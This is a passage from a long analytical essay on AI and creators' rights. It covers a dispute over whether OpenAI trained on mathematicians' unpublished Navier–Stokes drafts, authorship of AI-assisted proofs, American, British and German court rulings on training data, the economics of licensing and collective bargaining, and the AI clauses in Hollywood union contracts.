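- If she rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even though she has opted out.
- Codex has a separate setting for "full environments", meaning the wider workspace in which it carries out a task. Changing the ChatGPT settings does not affect it.

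Co-authors also depend on each other's settings. If one opts out but another pastes the same draft into an ordinary personal account, OpenAI may train on it. Safer options existed before September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* programme, launched that July, gives selected researchers and up to four collaborators a workspace whose contents the company does not train on by default.

OpenAI also says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. This protects privacy, since a reader of the data should not be able to tell who wrote it, but it doesn't protect unpublished ideas. A model could still learn the construction of the force, the part Buckmaster cared about most, from a draft without his name on it. Removing his name would also make it harder for OpenAI to check later whether his drafts were in the data, which may be why it could not rule out that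 they were.

A single draft among an enormous number of texts usually has little effect on a model, though models do sometimes memorize rare passages. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter claimed to have planted hundreds of unique strings in conversations with all the big providers and said very few had reappeared. Others replied that a company might filter out meaningless strings while keeping a brilliant proof. The same thread quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve its products "in a holistic way", as every such company does. This could mean training on the drafts, or only learning from millions of ratings which kinds of answer people find useful. Learning from ratings would make a model better at mathematics in general without teaching it anyone's method.

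OpenAI had been training the model since August 28, nearly two weeks after the pair's result, and Buckmaster wrote that the company was "openly admitting they used training data from a period after we found our result". That goes too far, because the date when training began does not show when OpenAI collected the data. The dates show only that the drafts could have been included. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepted that OpenAI had followed rumours of a promising strategy but said it was unfair to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's sessions.

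TNW listed the facts that would settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI was entitled to train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. None appears to have come out since, yet the accusation has become harsher. The Week's *Proof* (2026), a round-up of press comment from October, describes the two mathematicians as claiming that OpenAI "ripped off" their unpublished work, a much stronger phrase than anything in Buckmaster's original statement. OpenAI recognized the pair's priority on the forced Euler result and said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize, but it announced no change to how it trains on conversations.

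If a default setting did put the drafts in the training data, OpenAI may well have had permission under its terms, but most people would not call that consent in the sense artists use the word. British creators rejected their government's opt-out plan for the same reason. The mathematicians were at least customers who could turn the setting off, unlike the illustrators whose work was used to train Stable Diffusion.

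Nobody disputes that a company heard outsiders were close to a famous result and put enormous resources into getting there too, which no privacy setting would have prevented. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, asked what happens when the company that supplies scientists with their tools can also outspend them. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, which hardly any mathematician could pay. Competing for a result is normal in science, and the Clay Institute's prize invites it, but a mathematician who expects to lose has a reason to keep quiet about promising work. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, writing in the New York Times, asked why anyone would present early results at a conference if an AI company could then "steal the thunder".

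### Credit without ownership

The dispute had little to do with legal ownership. Copyright can protect the wording of a proof but not the theorem or the method, so nobody owns the fact that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity. Under American law, nobody owns the wording either if a model wrote the proof unaided. OpenAI's terms assign outputs to users, but this doesn't help Buckmaster, because owning every line Codex wrote for him would not make him the first to prove anything.

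Mathematicians compete for credit, which affects who gets jobs, grants and prizes. OpenAI seems to have understood this. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that "all the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan". He later presented the offer as generous, and in one sense it was, but it treated credit for a proof the pair had never seen as something OpenAI could give away. Readers use a byline to find out who did the work and who can answer for it, which they couldn't do if an author were chosen to settle a dispute.

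OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company. It is the only listed author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a 1946 question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the blog had named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, and Bubeck objected. He considered the result an achievement of the whole company and did not want to single out "people at the end of the funnel". The blog agreed with him about this paper but expected authorship to cause problems in the future.

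Bubeck is right that the engineers who built the model contributed more than whoever typed the last prompt, but mathematicians outside OpenAI had contributed earlier. The European Mathematical Society (2026) welcomed the Navier–Stokes proof as a milestone and pointed out that its strategy is closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI's paper cites them, but its announcement on X did not mention them. A month earlier, after OpenAI had published ten other results, the mathematician Stephen Miller complained that the company was "running roughshod over the work of others who came before them". He believed that one of the results relied on a paper he had published in 2016. OpenAI promised updates in line with standard academic practice.

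Naming the model as the author would be more informative than naming a company, because readers would learn which system did the work. But the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose position most publishers follow, according to Computational Complexity, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. OpenAI's practice avoids this problem, since a company can correct or withdraw a paper, although a reader with a question about a specific passage may not know whom to ask. Putting either the model's or the company's name in a byline also advertises a commercial product.

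Some physicists tried a compromise in February 2026. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a paper by four theorists that also lists Kevin Weil, the executive who had explained Friar's remarks a few weeks earlier. He appears as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the physicists had used extensively. This puts a responsible human in the byline, but he is there because he works for the company that sells the tool. Executives at microscope companies aren't expected to sign biology papers, although microscopes, unlike ChatGPT, don't suggest what to look for.

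Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which would reserve authorship for people. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, the declaration's recommendations to researchers include disclosing the tools they use, taking responsibility for correctness, trying to attribute ideas properly, and affirming "the humanity of authorship". The signatories worry that software that draws on a huge published literature without citing it will undermine attribution. They also fear that private companies will come to dominate research and favour problems that suit their machines over problems that matter more to mathematics. Both fears resemble those of the illustrators, but mathematicians normally want others to use their published work for free, as long as they are credited.

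Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* mentions several mathematicians who share these worries but declined to sign the declaration because they think a system that has generated a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The newsletter defends the declaration's authorship rule as a political statement about what mathematics should be rather than as a logical consequence of the concept of an author, and that is the better defence. A byline that lists only humans can mislead if a machine had the main idea, which is presumably why the declaration also includes a request for disclosure.

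## Whether copyright limits AI companies' power or adds to it

Novelists, illustrators and newspapers, unlike mathematicians, need to sell their published work. Many of them have asked courts to make AI companies get permission before training on it. Supporters of these lawsuits see copyright as one of the few restraints on the companies. Opponents, who include longtime critics of big technology firms, expect that requiring permission would leave AI to the few developers that can afford licences, and that publishers and record labels would keep most of the fees.

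### Fair use and the first rulings

A company has to copy works to train a model on them, and American law generally forbids copying without permission. The company's main defence is fair use, for which judges weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work, since copyright protects a novel more strongly than a factual report;
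3. how much of the work the defendant copied;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors rather than count them. The first favours a "transformative" use, meaning one with a different purpose from the original. AI companies usually do well on it, because extracting patterns from novels is a different purpose from reading them. Companies copy whole works, which counts against them under the third factor unless their purpose requires it. Most of the argument is about the fourth factor.

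Two federal judges in the same California district ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025, one in a case against Anthropic and the other in a case against Meta. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training the chatbot Claude on the books of the three authors who sued was fair use. But Anthropic had also saved more than seven million pirated books to a "central library" and would not necessarily train on all of them, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Alsup held that this violated the authors' rights. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) describes the library claim, which the authors suing Meta had not made, as critical to his decision.

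In *Richard Kadrey, et al., v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen writers, mostly famous novelists, sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California ruled for Meta, but his opinion is mostly a warning to AI companies. He thought training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases, because the models could flood the market with competing works (market dilution).

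Chhabria gave the example of a model trained on biographies of Lyndon B. Johnson, which could generate any number of new ones without copying a sentence. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies would lose sales, and fewer people would write them. Alsup had seen no legal harm in this kind of competition. He compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which could also produce "an explosion of competing works". Chhabria called the analogy inapt because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time a writer would need.

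He is right about the scale, but large-scale competition is not unlawful in itself. The copying matters because the company needed books to build the competing product. But it did not need any particular book. A model trained without one obscure biography of Johnson would dilute the market for that biography just as much. A court that accepts the theory will have to decide whether each author can claim for harm caused by training on everybody's books.

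The authors suing Meta barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it. They argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, which Chhabria found too short to matter, and that Meta had cost them the fees they could have charged for training. He held that they had no right to that market. As the Mass Law Blog explains, the owner in such a claim defines a market in training licences and then claims harm because nobody bought one. On that reasoning, every unpaid use would harm a market. It is a little odd that Meta won because its opponents had "made the wrong arguments", since the defendant has to prove fair use. But Chhabria limited the result to those thirteen authors.

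Alsup's ruling on training is also narrow. His fair use finding applies only to the three authors who sued, because he certified a class of authors and publishers only for the piracy claims, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out. Anthropic's deputy general counsel said in July 2026 that fair use for training on books "remains the law today", but the ruling is one trial judge's view, and another judge in the same district has sharply criticized his reasoning.

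### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated books, in which damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. It is the largest known copyright settlement in the United States. These figures come from the Authors Guild and from Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), which tracks the case for authors:

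| | |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1.5 billion |
| Lawyers' fees, expenses and other costs | about $122 million |
| Eligible works | 482,460 |
| Works claimed | 440,490 (91.3%) |
| Payment per claimed work | about $3,127 |
| First instalment, from November 23, 2026 | $2,203.56 |
| Author's half, if a publisher shares the payment equally | about $1,564 |

Many authors whose books were in the pirated libraries will get nothing. A work qualified only if it was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Registration is often the publisher's job. Writer Beware quotes an author who lost the payment on three books because her first publisher had not registered them. The same publisher will take half the money for the two it did register. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors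 for its failures to register their books.

The Authors Guild predicted in 2025 that the settlement would "foster further licensing", because AI companies now faced enormous potential liability for taking books from illegal sources. But under Alsup's ruling a developer can avoid that liability by buying a copy. A second-hand paperback at $10 costs about a third of one percent of the settlement payment per book, and its author earns nothing from the sale. The settlement therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to stop using pirate sites than to negotiate with authors.

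### Ross and The New York Times

On September 29, 2026, an American appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, in a case about a legal search engine. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto had founded Ross Intelligence to answer lawyers' questions in plain language. Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of legal points that appear above each judgment. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*.

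Ross then hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant", so that the program could learn what a good answer looked like. The memo writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held that copyright protected the 2,243 headnotes at issue and that Ross's use of them was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

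The judges treated this as "an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that Ross's program was not generative. It found passages in existing judgments, which nobody owns, and wrote nothing itself. Even so, Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks generative AI companies should be worried (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours fair use, criticizes the court in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) for protecting headnotes that mostly restate the law. Lawyers expect other courts to face arguments based on the ruling almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

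Copyright should help owners most where a model competes with the works it learned from. A song generator trained on recordings and sold to people who want songs resembles Ross more closely than a chatbot that learned grammar from novels and uses it to explain plumbing. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that the trial judge in Ross also counted harm to a potential market for training data, a theory Chhabria rejected. In a brief with the screenwriters' union, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity urged the appeals court to recognize lost licence fees and market dilution as well as direct competition.

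The larger test is the case The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. The Times and other publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. At the US minimum of $750 per registered work, damages would total $8.1 billion if the court counted each work separately. Both sides have asked the judge to decide the fair use question without a trial, and the judge had not ruled by early November 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

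The US government supports OpenAI and told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts it had selected from 20 supportive briefs, leaving out any that backed the publishers. The publishers argue that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

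Wikimedia takes a position between the two, that training the models was probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. The distinction makes sense under the fourth factor. Using old news reports to help teach a model English may never drive readers away from the Times, but a chatbot that repeats this morning's report gives people a reason not to visit the site.

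### Britain and Germany

Courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of its training data. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. The High Court disagreed because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow claim over trademarks that appeared in some outputs, and later got permission to appeal on whether the model was a copy.

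A week later, the Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The judges held that the model had memorized the lyrics, that this was copying, and that Germany's exception for data mining did not cover it. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and could still appeal.

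The facts explain some of the difference. Famous lyrics appear on thousands of websites, so a model trains on them many times, but it may train on an agency photograph only once. A songwriter with a hit therefore has a better chance of proving that a model contains her work than an illustrator such as Greg Rutkowski, even though both had their work used as training data.

Britain has not changed its copyright law. The government no longer prefers the opt-out plan, and in March 2026 it decided that it needed more evidence before choosing an alternative. Companies therefore still need permission for most commercial training in Britain, but Getty's case suggests that this does little to protect British creators when developers train abroad. To close this gap, Parliament would have to set conditions for models sold in Britain regardless of where companies trained them, and some companies might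 then not offer their models there.

### The right to refuse

Carrier and Slater's *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (2025) argued that limits on copyright help prevent monopoly and that weakening them would strengthen the largest technology companies. The copyright blog Copyhype (2025) replied that AI companies pay their engineers, chip makers and electricity suppliers, and nobody calls those payments a threat to competition. In its view, only creators are expected to supply a valuable input for free, and they have little bargaining power if they cannot refuse.

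The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks that even with more copyright, creators would have little bargaining power because they depend on a handful of powerful intermediaries. The writer Cory Doctorow compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will also take. A record label or games studio could require artists to sign over any new right to get work. The legal scholar Carys Craig similarly argues in *The AI-Copyright Trap* that copyright may satisfy a few powerful organizations while harming the vulnerable creators who find it most attractive.

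How well this argument holds depends on who owns the training rights. According to the Northern District of California opinion, Meta found when it tried to license books that individual authors, not publishers, generally held those rights. Those authors can refuse a deal that their publisher wants. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 each to let Microsoft train on a book for three years, with an equal payment to the publisher, and authors could say no. Newspapers usually own their staff's articles from the start, and many commissioned illustrators have signed their rights away. Publishers can also ask for training rights in new contracts, which a first-time novelist may find hard to refuse.

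Copyright gives authors who keep it control over their own books, which matters to people who object to training on principle. But a single novelist has little leverage, so many authors would have to refuse together to raise the price AI companies pay.

### Small developers

The EFF also objects that licensing would shut out new competitors. Developers train the largest models on billions or even trillions of works, and the EFF sees no feasible way to identify all the owners. Even if a new company could find them, it could rarely afford the prices that established developers pay.

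Copyhype answers that data is expensive even without licences. Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, and spent "tens of millions of dollars" on a similar project, whose existence it treated as a trade secret. A new company could not easily do the same. Copyhype also cites the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who argues that if nobody can charge for data, only large firms with other sources of revenue can pay to produce it. *Polyphonic AI Regulation* likewise points to established companies' control over computing and private data sets.

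History supports Copyhype's view of what caused the concentration. The largest developers reached their position while paying for very little of their training data, so licence fees cannot have put them there. But fees could still make it harder for others to catch up, because a company that trained its first models on free material keeps much of what it learned, while a later rival would have to pay from the beginning.

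Licensing would probably burden start-ups more than large companies. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, when the company expected between $2 billion and $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025. Meta could afford that, but most start-ups could not. However, a start-up without $100 million for data could hardly pay for the computing needed to train a leading model either. For the largest models, licensing would therefore mostly exclude companies that already cannot afford the computing.

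Licence fees matter more for specialized models, which need less computing, and Ross is the best example. It offered lawyers an alternative to Westlaw and wanted to pay for Westlaw's headnotes, but Thomson Reuters refused. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross shut its service in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Thomson Reuters used the same headnotes to train its own AI search function. In this case, copyright helped a large company against a small one that could not get a licence.

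Ross could instead have had lawyers write the questions without looking at Westlaw, since it already had about ten million judgments that anyone could use and was paying for 25,000 memos anyway. That might have cost more and taken longer, but Ross would not have needed Thomson Reuters' permission. A music start-up has no equivalent option, because there is no collection of modern songs that nobody owns.

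### Where the licensing money goes

The Anthropic settlement offers the clearest figures on how authors and publishers divide payments, although it compensates them for piracy. Bloomsbury announced that the settlement included 14,087 of its titles. Writer Beware estimated that the publisher would receive about $21 million, based on half of roughly $3,000 per title, while an author with one such book would get about $1,500. Many authors resented this, but Bloomsbury's total is large because it has thousands of books. Where authors and publishers split the money equally, each group receives the same amount. Self-published authors and those whose rights have reverted to them get the full payment. An equal split also gives authors a larger share than ordinary book royalties do.

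Record labels have disclosed much less. When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner settled with Suno the following month, both labels promised that artists could choose whether to join the new services and would earn money from them. Neither published the price or the artists' share, which will depend partly on recording contracts that are also private. Irving Azoff, a veteran manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, predicted that artists would end up with scraps. The labels haven't disclosed enough for outsiders to confirm his prediction or verify the promises.

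The labels have licensed smaller developers too. Klay, a music start-up, signed agreements with Universal, Sony and Warner in November 2025, before releasing a product to the public. This counts against the claim that only the richest firms can get licences. But Klay had designed its service around the labels' wishes, and a start-up with an idea they disliked might have had no one else to ask for a licence. Universal insisted that Udio keep its songs inside the service, which shows that a label can use a licence to decide what a product does as well as what it costs.

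News deals are larger, at least among those with reported prices. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year. These payments go to the publishers, and American reporters generally have no automatic claim to a share because their articles are works made for hire. France's Le Monde is an exception and gives its journalists a quarter of such revenue. News licensing therefore fits the EFF's prediction about intermediaries better than the book settlement does, though the money can also protect reporters' jobs by keeping a newspaper open.

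A small company can share its revenue with publishers instead of paying them a large sum up front. ProRata, an American start-up with an AI search service, signed up hundreds of publications by offering them half of its revenue. This works for a company that needs articles to answer questions, because it can see which ones it used. It would be much harder for a developer training a general model, which has no record of which articles it used for a given answer.

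### Bargaining together

Collective licensing would solve some of these problems, because a developer would not have to find each owner. Copyhype expects voluntary schemes to appear if there is demand for licensed data. The Mass Law Blog suggests that legislation for collective or compulsory licences might deal with market dilution better than lawsuits. Meta found no organization that could license books for training on behalf of American authors, but in Sweden the songwriters' society STIM introduced a collective AI licence for music in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a small Stockholm company.

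A fee based on revenue would also answer much of the EFF's concern about small developers. At a rate of 2%, a start-up with sales of $500,000 would owe $10,000, while Meta would have owed between $40 million and $60 million on its expected generative AI revenue for 2025. If Meta's fee were split equally among the 440,490 works claimed in the Anthropic settlement, each would earn between about $90 and $136 for the year, before administrative costs. But many more works would share the money, including articles, pictures and websites, so most creators should expect a small payment unless the industry's revenue grows enormously.

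Someone would also have to decide which society represents which creators. Authors and songwriters have long-established societies, but many illustrators belong to none. Rutkowski may not own every picture he painted for games publishers, so a society could pay him, his clients or both. It would need to choose between equal payments for each work, which favour people with many minor works, and payments based on popularity, which favour people who are already successful. Record labels and publishers would want seats on the board, and if they controlled it, the society would reproduce the imbalance the EFF complains about.

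In the United States, antitrust law is a further obstacle. It generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, and it treats freelance illustrators as competing businesses. If a thousand of them agreed on a minimum licensing fee, they could be breaking a law meant to restrain monopolies, even though each AI company they faced was far more powerful. Employees can bargain through a union without this risk. A 2023 bill would have let independent musicians negotiate jointly with streaming services and AI developers, but Congress did not pass it.

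The two largest American songwriters' societies, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under court-supervised agreements with the government since 1941. They can sell licences to their whole catalogues, but in return they generally have to license anyone who applies, and a federal judge can set the price if the two sides disagree. A similar arrangement for AI would help small developers, because no society could refuse them a licence the way Thomson Reuters refused Ross. Creators would be paid, but they would lose most of their power to refuse, which Copyhype presents as the most valuable part of copyright.

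Doctorow would rather give creative workers the right to bargain collectively than give them more copyright. Collective bargaining would help them against publishers and labels as well as AI companies, and it would not depend on who owned a particular picture. But including freelancers would require a change in the law, and workers would still need to have something the companies wanted to buy.

The New York Times case could decide how much they have to offer. If the courts hold that training is fair use, American developers will not need a licence for material they can lawfully obtain, and a collecting society will have little to sell them. News publishers could still charge for fast access to new articles, especially if the courts accept Wikimedia's distinction and require permission to reproduce articles in answers. Rutkowski would be in a weaker position, since companies already have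 copies of his paintings.

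## How the fear of appropriation bears on work and pay

Many people fear that their work is training the system that will replace them. Copyright does little for most of them, however the courts rule on fair use, because they don't own what they make. An animator at Disney, a programmer at a bank and a screenwriter on a television series all work for a company that holds the copyright, so the company gets the money if an AI developer pays to train on their work.

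The fear of appropriation covers three harms that can occur separately. A copywriter loses income when her clients turn to ChatGPT, whether or not the model learned from her copy. A voice actor loses control of her voice when a program speaks new lines in it, even if she earns as much as before. When an employer records how an office worker uses his computer, the worker has to produce training data as part of his job, possibly for software that will later do that job.

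Copyright protects recordings and scripts, but not a voice or a way of working. The right of publicity or laws on biometric data (measurements of a person's body, such as a voiceprint) may protect a voice. AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media* reports that the songwriter Jason Isbell is leading a class action against the song generator Suno under both kinds of law, with no copyright claim. The Chicks and 15 others joined it in November 2026. This approach is attractive for recording artists because a label often owns their recordings but not their voices.

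### Work made for hire

The rule that gives American employers the copyright in their employees' work can also cover commissioned work, but only if both sides sign an agreement and the work falls into one of nine categories, which include contributions to a film. A painting for a game may not qualify, so a publisher will often ask the illustrator to sign over her copyright instead. She can usually reclaim it after 35 years, while an employee can't because the employer held the copyright from the start, but neither can do much about a model that a company trains on their work soon.

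In December 2025, Disney agreed to license hundreds of its characters to OpenAI's video generator, Sora, for three years. The deal covered animated, masked and creature characters but left out human faces and voices. The Nightly's *Disney signs $US1 billion deal with OpenAI* explains that Disney did not own the human likenesses. A user could put the teapot from *Beauty and the Beast* into a video, but it would not sound like Angela Lansbury, who voiced it. Disney would have needed permission to include the actors' voices, but it could license the animators' drawings without asking them. The Animation Guild, the animators' union, could only promise to raise the question of pay.

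The deal had collapsed by August 2026 (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). In November, Disney announced another with Adobe. The two companies will work on generative models tailored to Disney's own properties, which they describe as "human-centered and artist-led" (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) contrasts the investment with continuing layoffs and cost-cutting elsewhere at Disney. Concept artists make the early paintings that settle how a character or a place will look. If Disney trains a model on paintings its employees made, those artists cannot object under copyright, and a law requiring permission for all AI training would not change that, because Disney owns the paintings and can give the permission itself.

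### What happens to one script

Suppose a screenwriter writes an hour-long episode of an expensive drama for Netflix and is the only credited writer. Her union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), has a contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers that sets minimum terms for film and television writers. The production company owns her script. In return, the contract gives her residuals, which are extra payments when the company reuses the work. According to the WGA's summary of its 2026 contract, these come to $89,370 for the episode's first three years on Netflix, at the contract's opening rates.

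The contract sets no comparable rate for AI training:

| Use of the script | Who receives money | What the contract gives the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix streams the episode for three years | The company and the writer | $89,370 in residuals |
| The company sells a training licence to an outside developer of a public AI product | The company | Notice to her union, which can ask for talks about payment |
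| The company trains a model for its own use | Nobody | No set payment; her union can ask about the company's AI plans at regular meetings |
| A developer trains on the episode's subtitles without asking | Nobody, unless the company sues and wins or settles | No set payment |

The non-fiction authors who accepted HarperCollins's offer got $2,500 each because they had kept the right to refuse. The screenwriter may have a more valuable script and a stronger union, but she has no right to a particular sum. Her studio could choose to share the fee, and her agent could try to get a share written into her next contract, though most writers have too little bargaining power for that.

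Writers depend on their employers to enforce copyright against unauthorized AI training, and any damages would go to the employers first. In December 2024 the guild urged the studios to sue AI companies that had used film and television subtitles as training data. TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies* quotes the guild's complaint that the studios had "done nothing to stop this theft". Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. When Disney later licensed its characters to OpenAI, the guild objected in WGAE's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025) that Disney appeared to be sanctioning the theft of guild members' work.

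Writers who create original stories may have a better claim, because they can keep "separated rights", which the contract reserves to them even though the studio owns the copyright. The Writers Guild argues that these include the right to use the work for AI training, and that studios hold them in trust for the writer. If that is correct, a studio would need more than its own copyright to license such a script for AI training. The 2023 contract left the issue open. According to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, each side reserved its rights because the law was uncertain.

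### What the unions won

Writers and actors both struck in 2023, partly over AI. The writers' main gain was a rule about credit and pay. Henerson (2026) explains in the writers' guild magazine that AI text cannot count as the assigned or source material that would reduce a writer's fee or credit. Without this rule, a studio might have generated a bad script, hired a writer to fix it, and paid her the lower fee for a rewrite. A studio must also tell a writer when material it gives her contains AI text, and it cannot force her to use a program such as ChatGPT. The guild had met every major studio and found no evidence that any was using AI to generate scripts. The rule may have deterred them, or the programs may not yet have written scripts worth using.

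The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, concentrated on digital replicas, computer-generated copies of an actor's face, body or voice. Its 2023 film and television contract required producers to get an actor's consent to make a replica and to describe how they intended to use it. If a producer made the replica while employing the actor and used it to generate new scenes, the producer had to pay her for the days she would have worked on them. The contract did not stop producers from training models on footage they owned.

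Video game performers struck for longer, from July 2024 until June 2025, mainly over AI. Many of them supply only a voice or movements, which a program can reuse in any number of new scenes. Their 2025 agreement requires informed consent for replicas and lets them suspend that consent during a strike. It also sets minimum pay for replicas, which rises to seven and a half times the usual minimum when a game uses one to generate speech in real time, as a chatbot character would. The higher rate is sensible because such a character could speak indefinitely after one recording session.

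SAG-AFTRA got further on AI training in its 2025 commercials contracts, which members approved by 96.9% to 3.1%. SAG-AFTRA's *Board Approves Commercials Contracts* describes their terms as the union's first restrictions on using performers' work to train generative models. Advertisers may have had less to lose by agreeing, because they usually want a particular campaign rather than a library of footage to exploit for decades.

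The film and television studios conceded much less on training in 2026. Under the new clause, a studio must notify the guild if it grants a training licence and, if the guild asks, discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026). OpenAI's terms also use "if any" when they assign customers the company's rights in their output, so neither document guarantees that there will be any payment or rights to hand over.

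The clause applies only if the studio receives compensation, the other party is unaffiliated, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trained a private model would not have to give notice, so Disney's work with Adobe probably falls outside the clause, at least if the resulting models stay inside Disney. The A.V. Club wrote in *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* that licensing out writers' work would become only "slightly more onerous".

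Writers nevertheless approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, as the WGA announced in April. Their health fund was in trouble, with fewer jobs and fast-rising medical costs, and the contract brought it $280 million in new funding from the companies. A union has to choose how to use its bargaining power, and members who needed health insurance could reasonably put that ahead of a share of licence fees that might never amount to much.

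Actors made more progress on replicas. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes. Producers already needed consent to use a replica they had not made themselves, but they could negotiate any price. They must now pay at least the union's daily rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them. Actors also gain the right to refuse being dubbed into another language with a replica of their voice, though only for productions that begin filming from July 2027. During a strike, producers can't use a replica if they would need consent for it and the actor could refuse to work.

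| Agreement | Consent | Pay | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Studios can't require writers to use AI | AI drafts can't lower a writer's fee | Both sides reserved their rights |
| Film and TV actors, 2023 | Needed to make and use replicas | Days the actor would have worked, for new scenes with replicas made on the job | No ban |
| Game performers, 2025 | Needed for replicas | Minimum rates, with more for real-time speech | No general ban |
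| Commercials, 2025 | Needed for replicas | Payment for their use | Some restrictions |
| Writers, 2026 | Same as 2023 | Talks about licence fees, "if any" | Notice of some licences |
| Film and TV actors, 2026 | Extended to dubbing with replicas | Daily minimum and residuals for replicas made elsewhere | Notice of some licences |

The actors' 2026 contract also covers artificial performers who resemble no particular person, such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" who caused an outcry in 2025. Producers agree that they do not intend to give one a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must notify the union and bargain beforehand, and an arbitrator can award damages beyond what a human actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that the two sides did not define "significant additional value". Producers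 will presumably argue that saving money counts, and the union will reply that the value must be to the film.

These agreements regulate the use of a recognizable person far better than they regulate training. An actor has more leverage over a replica than over training, because the studio needs her face and audiences will notice it. When a model is trained on ten thousand performances, no one actor is visible in the result, and the studio already owns the footage. An artificial performer made this way could take work from actors without being a replica of any of them. The clause on artificial performers matters more to those actors than the consent rules do.

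### Recording staff to train models

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would use a tool called the Model Capability Initiative to log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, and would train its models on the data. Meta wants to build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer, and said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. It told employees it would not use the data for any other purpose.

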